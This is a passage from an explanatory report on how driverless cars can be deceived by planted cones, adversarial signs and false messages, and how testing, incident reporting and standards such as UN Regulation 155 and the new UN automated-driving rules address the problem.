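A road authority can also tell cars about a closure directly, by short-range radio or over the mobile network. A digital signature proves who sent the message. The authority signs the message with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes even one digit of the message, the check fails. An expiry time lets the car reject a genuine message that someone recorded and sent again a week later.

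A signed message can still be false. A worker could enter the wrong lane, or a thief could take a works van with its transmitter. A car with a valid key could send a false warning of ice. The authority can cancel a key once it knows about the misuse, but until then cars will accept messages signed with it.

Some of this equipment is already in use. Since 2019, Volkswagen has sold cars in Europe that exchange signed warnings by radio, and some motorway operators there broadcast roadworks warnings to them. But coverage is far from complete, and the UN group writing rules for automated driving has left connectivity for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

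Signed messages are most useful when someone hides or removes a genuine cue. If people move the cones at a closed ramp, as they did in San Francisco in 2024, a car that has received a signed closure message will still have the ramp marked as closed.

Closure messages can't show that a lone cone is fake. A missing message, like a missing permit, is weak evidence of a fake, because genuine closures without a message would probably far outnumber fake ones. Many of those genuine closures would be emergency repairs, where ignoring the cones could be most dangerous.

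### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is the last protection, but drivers may not realise that they need to step in. In *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) showed 100 car owners a stop sign with an adversarial pattern and a road with a dirty-looking patch designed to confuse lane detection. The participants could tell that these looked different from a normal sign and road, but they tended to think that the car's software would handle them, especially the dirty-looking road.

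Each participant also watched a simulation video of one of the attacks. In the dirty-road video, the car drifted into an oncoming truck. Participants wanted to take over in both cases, but they didn't think either was an attack. This was an online survey, so it doesn't show how quickly they would have reacted in a real car. But someone who thinks the car can handle a dirty patch has no reason to grab the wheel before it drifts.

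A driverless car has to protect itself, and slowing down is usually the best first step when its sensor data may be deceptive. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. If the data is still in doubt, the car can stop in a minimal risk condition or ask remote staff for help.

The UN's new rules use "mitigated risk condition" instead, which is arguably more accurate because a stopped car can still block an ambulance or leave a passenger stuck beside someone who is harassing them. On a freeway, another vehicle may hit the stopped car from behind.

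If a prankster wants the car to stop, a safe stop gives them what they want. Companies accept this because a blocked street is usually better than an injured person, but it means that every new detector adds another way for pranksters to stop the car. Someone who can't make a car misread a sign may still be able to make its sensors give conflicting readings. If the car responds by stopping, the result is much the same as putting a cone on its bonnet.

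Remote staff can free a few cars quickly, but not hundreds. Suppose a trick stopped 300 of Waymo's 3,000 cars at once. If each of the 70 or so agents on duty needed ten minutes per car, the last 20 cars would wait 40 minutes for help. Cars that needed help for ordinary reasons would have to wait too.

Such delays can happen without an attacker. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo said afterwards that a surge of requests from cars at dark junctions had delayed some responses.

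One remedy is to let an agent answer once for every car in the same situation. An agent who confirms that a junction's lights are out could clear all the cars waiting there, but a wrong answer would affect them all. Extra staff on call would avoid that problem, but the company would have to pay them to wait for an emergency that may never happen.

### Why past mileage isn't enough

The risk from a particular trick is the product of three quantities:

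harm per mile = attempts per mile × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm when it succeeds

A driving record measures how well a car handles only those tricks that people have already tried. If nobody tried a certain trick in Waymo's first 270 million driverless miles, the company could be 95% confident that people had been trying it less than once every 90 million miles on average. At 4 million miles a week, that is at most one attempt every five months or so.

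This holds only while people behave as they did before. If a video of the trick spreads and 100 people copy it in a week, there will be one attempt every 40,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the supposed maximum. The record also wouldn't show how many of those attempts would succeed, because it contains none.

Shared software makes this worse. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of being vulnerable to a certain patch, about 40 would be vulnerable if the cars were as different from one another as human drivers are. If they all run the same software, there is a 1% chance that all 4,000 are vulnerable. The average is the same, but the worst case is 100 times as bad, and someone who finds a weakness in one car can use it on every other.

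Shared software also makes repairs faster, since a company can update the whole fleet within days or weeks. Companies could limit the damage from any new weaknesses an update introduces by sending it to a small part of the fleet first. But if the update protects against a trick people are already using, the rest of the fleet stays exposed for longer.

### Tests that would count

To estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, a company needs testers who act as adaptive attackers. It should also publish the threat model they worked under and how long they had, so that outsiders can judge whether attacks failed because the defence was strong or because the test was weak.

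How much time and money testers needed to deceive the car is a more useful measure than how many of their attempts failed. When testers keep changing their approach, their failures don't put a limit on the next idea's chance of success. If two experts with full access to the software needed three months to find a trick that worked, a casual amateur probably won't find one, though the experts' trick would still work for anyone who copied it.

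To measure harm, testers have to observe how the whole car behaves. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that static benchmarks rarely capture how an attack affects safety. But they scored 30 defences with their own system, which rates speed, ability to handle new threats, interpretability and efficient use of resources. A defence could score well on all four without having been tested in a moving car.

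For a hidden stop sign, the test should record whether the car stopped before the junction and, if not, how fast it entered. For a false obstacle, it should record how hard the car braked with another vehicle behind it, and for a ring of cones, how long the car took to get free. The test should also include genuine signs and closures.

Only incident reports can show how many attempts people make to deceive cars. The UN rules will require manufacturers to monitor their cars after release and to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Cars will also have to carry a recorder for safety-relevant data.

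This may not capture many pranks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an industry paper, some reporting thresholds depend on the triggers of a car's crash recorder. Cones on a quiet street would probably not set these off. A better system would also record deliberate stops, how long they lasted, the software version and failed attempts.

### Standards and regulation

Several standards and rules deal with part of the problem, but most of them treat attacks on electronics separately from mistakes about the road.

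| Standard or rule | What it asks for | Deliberate deception from outside the car | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 155 | A cyber security management system and a risk assessment for each vehicle type | Covers forged messages and false satellite-positioning signals, but not cones | In force since 2021 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A process for finding and reducing cyber security risks | Depends on the threats that the company's own analysis identifies | Published in 2021; voluntary |
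| ISO 21448 | Control of hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design falls short | Excludes cyberattacks, but covers similar situations with innocent causes | Published in 2022; voluntary |
| UL 4600 | A safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough | Depends on the hazards in the safety case and the evidence for handling them | First published in 2020; voluntary |
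| UN rules on automated driving | A safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after release | Covers some of it indirectly, through the comparison with a human driver | Approved in June 2026; the UN regulation is not yet in force |

A planted cone fits badly into this scheme. Nobody has hacked the car, so it isn't a cyberattack in the usual sense, and the car may be working as its designers intended. A company could still use ISO 21448 to prepare for cones that the wind has blown into the road or that a crew has forgotten. This would help against some pranks, because the right response to a cone often doesn't depend on why it is there. But such work starts from what is likely to happen by chance, so it can miss unlikely placements that a prankster would choose because they work.

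Under Regulation 155, national authorities can also judge a company's methods differently from one another. Under UN guidance, an authority should share its cyber security information at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, so that other authorities can comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN rules on automated driving, the newest and broadest, require a car to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is quite demanding for adversarial examples, since a careful person would still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it. It is much weaker for planted cones, because a careful person would usually obey those too. But a human driver could get out and ask somebody, or move the cones, so the comparison might still count against a car that sat there for half an hour.

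The rules don't set a simple test for any of this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that Japan's representative told the UN forum the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a problem in which attackers keep changing tactics, because any fixed list of tricks would soon go out of date. But it also makes the assessment depend heavily on whether the assessor asks about deliberate deception and knows what good evidence looks like.

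Under draft guidance for the rules, the car needs a way to detect and respond to instructions from police and other road safety agents, which may come through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. People can imitate all of these. The manufacturer may also rely on remote staff, or let the agent drive the car, which would be a serious problem if the agent were an impostor.

Another proposal for the guidance, from SAE, would treat problems discovered after release as an unreasonable safety risk only if an analysis of their frequency and severity supports this. Past frequency is a poor guide to how often people will use a trick that has just appeared in a popular video, so an assessor should also ask how easily others could copy it.

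The guidance won't create new obligations. It was due to go before the UN forum in November 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The drafting group has listed remote assistance for later work, though driverless cars already depend on it when someone blocks them.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum approved the rules on 24 June 2026. They can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object to the draft regulation, numbered 185. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)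 gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the approval.

The United States belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, under which each country decides how much of a matching technical regulation to put into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing. NHTSA is also replacing its 2017 guidance on automated driving. According to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency plans to publish drafts one chapter at a time for public comment, so there is still time to ask for a chapter on deliberate deception.
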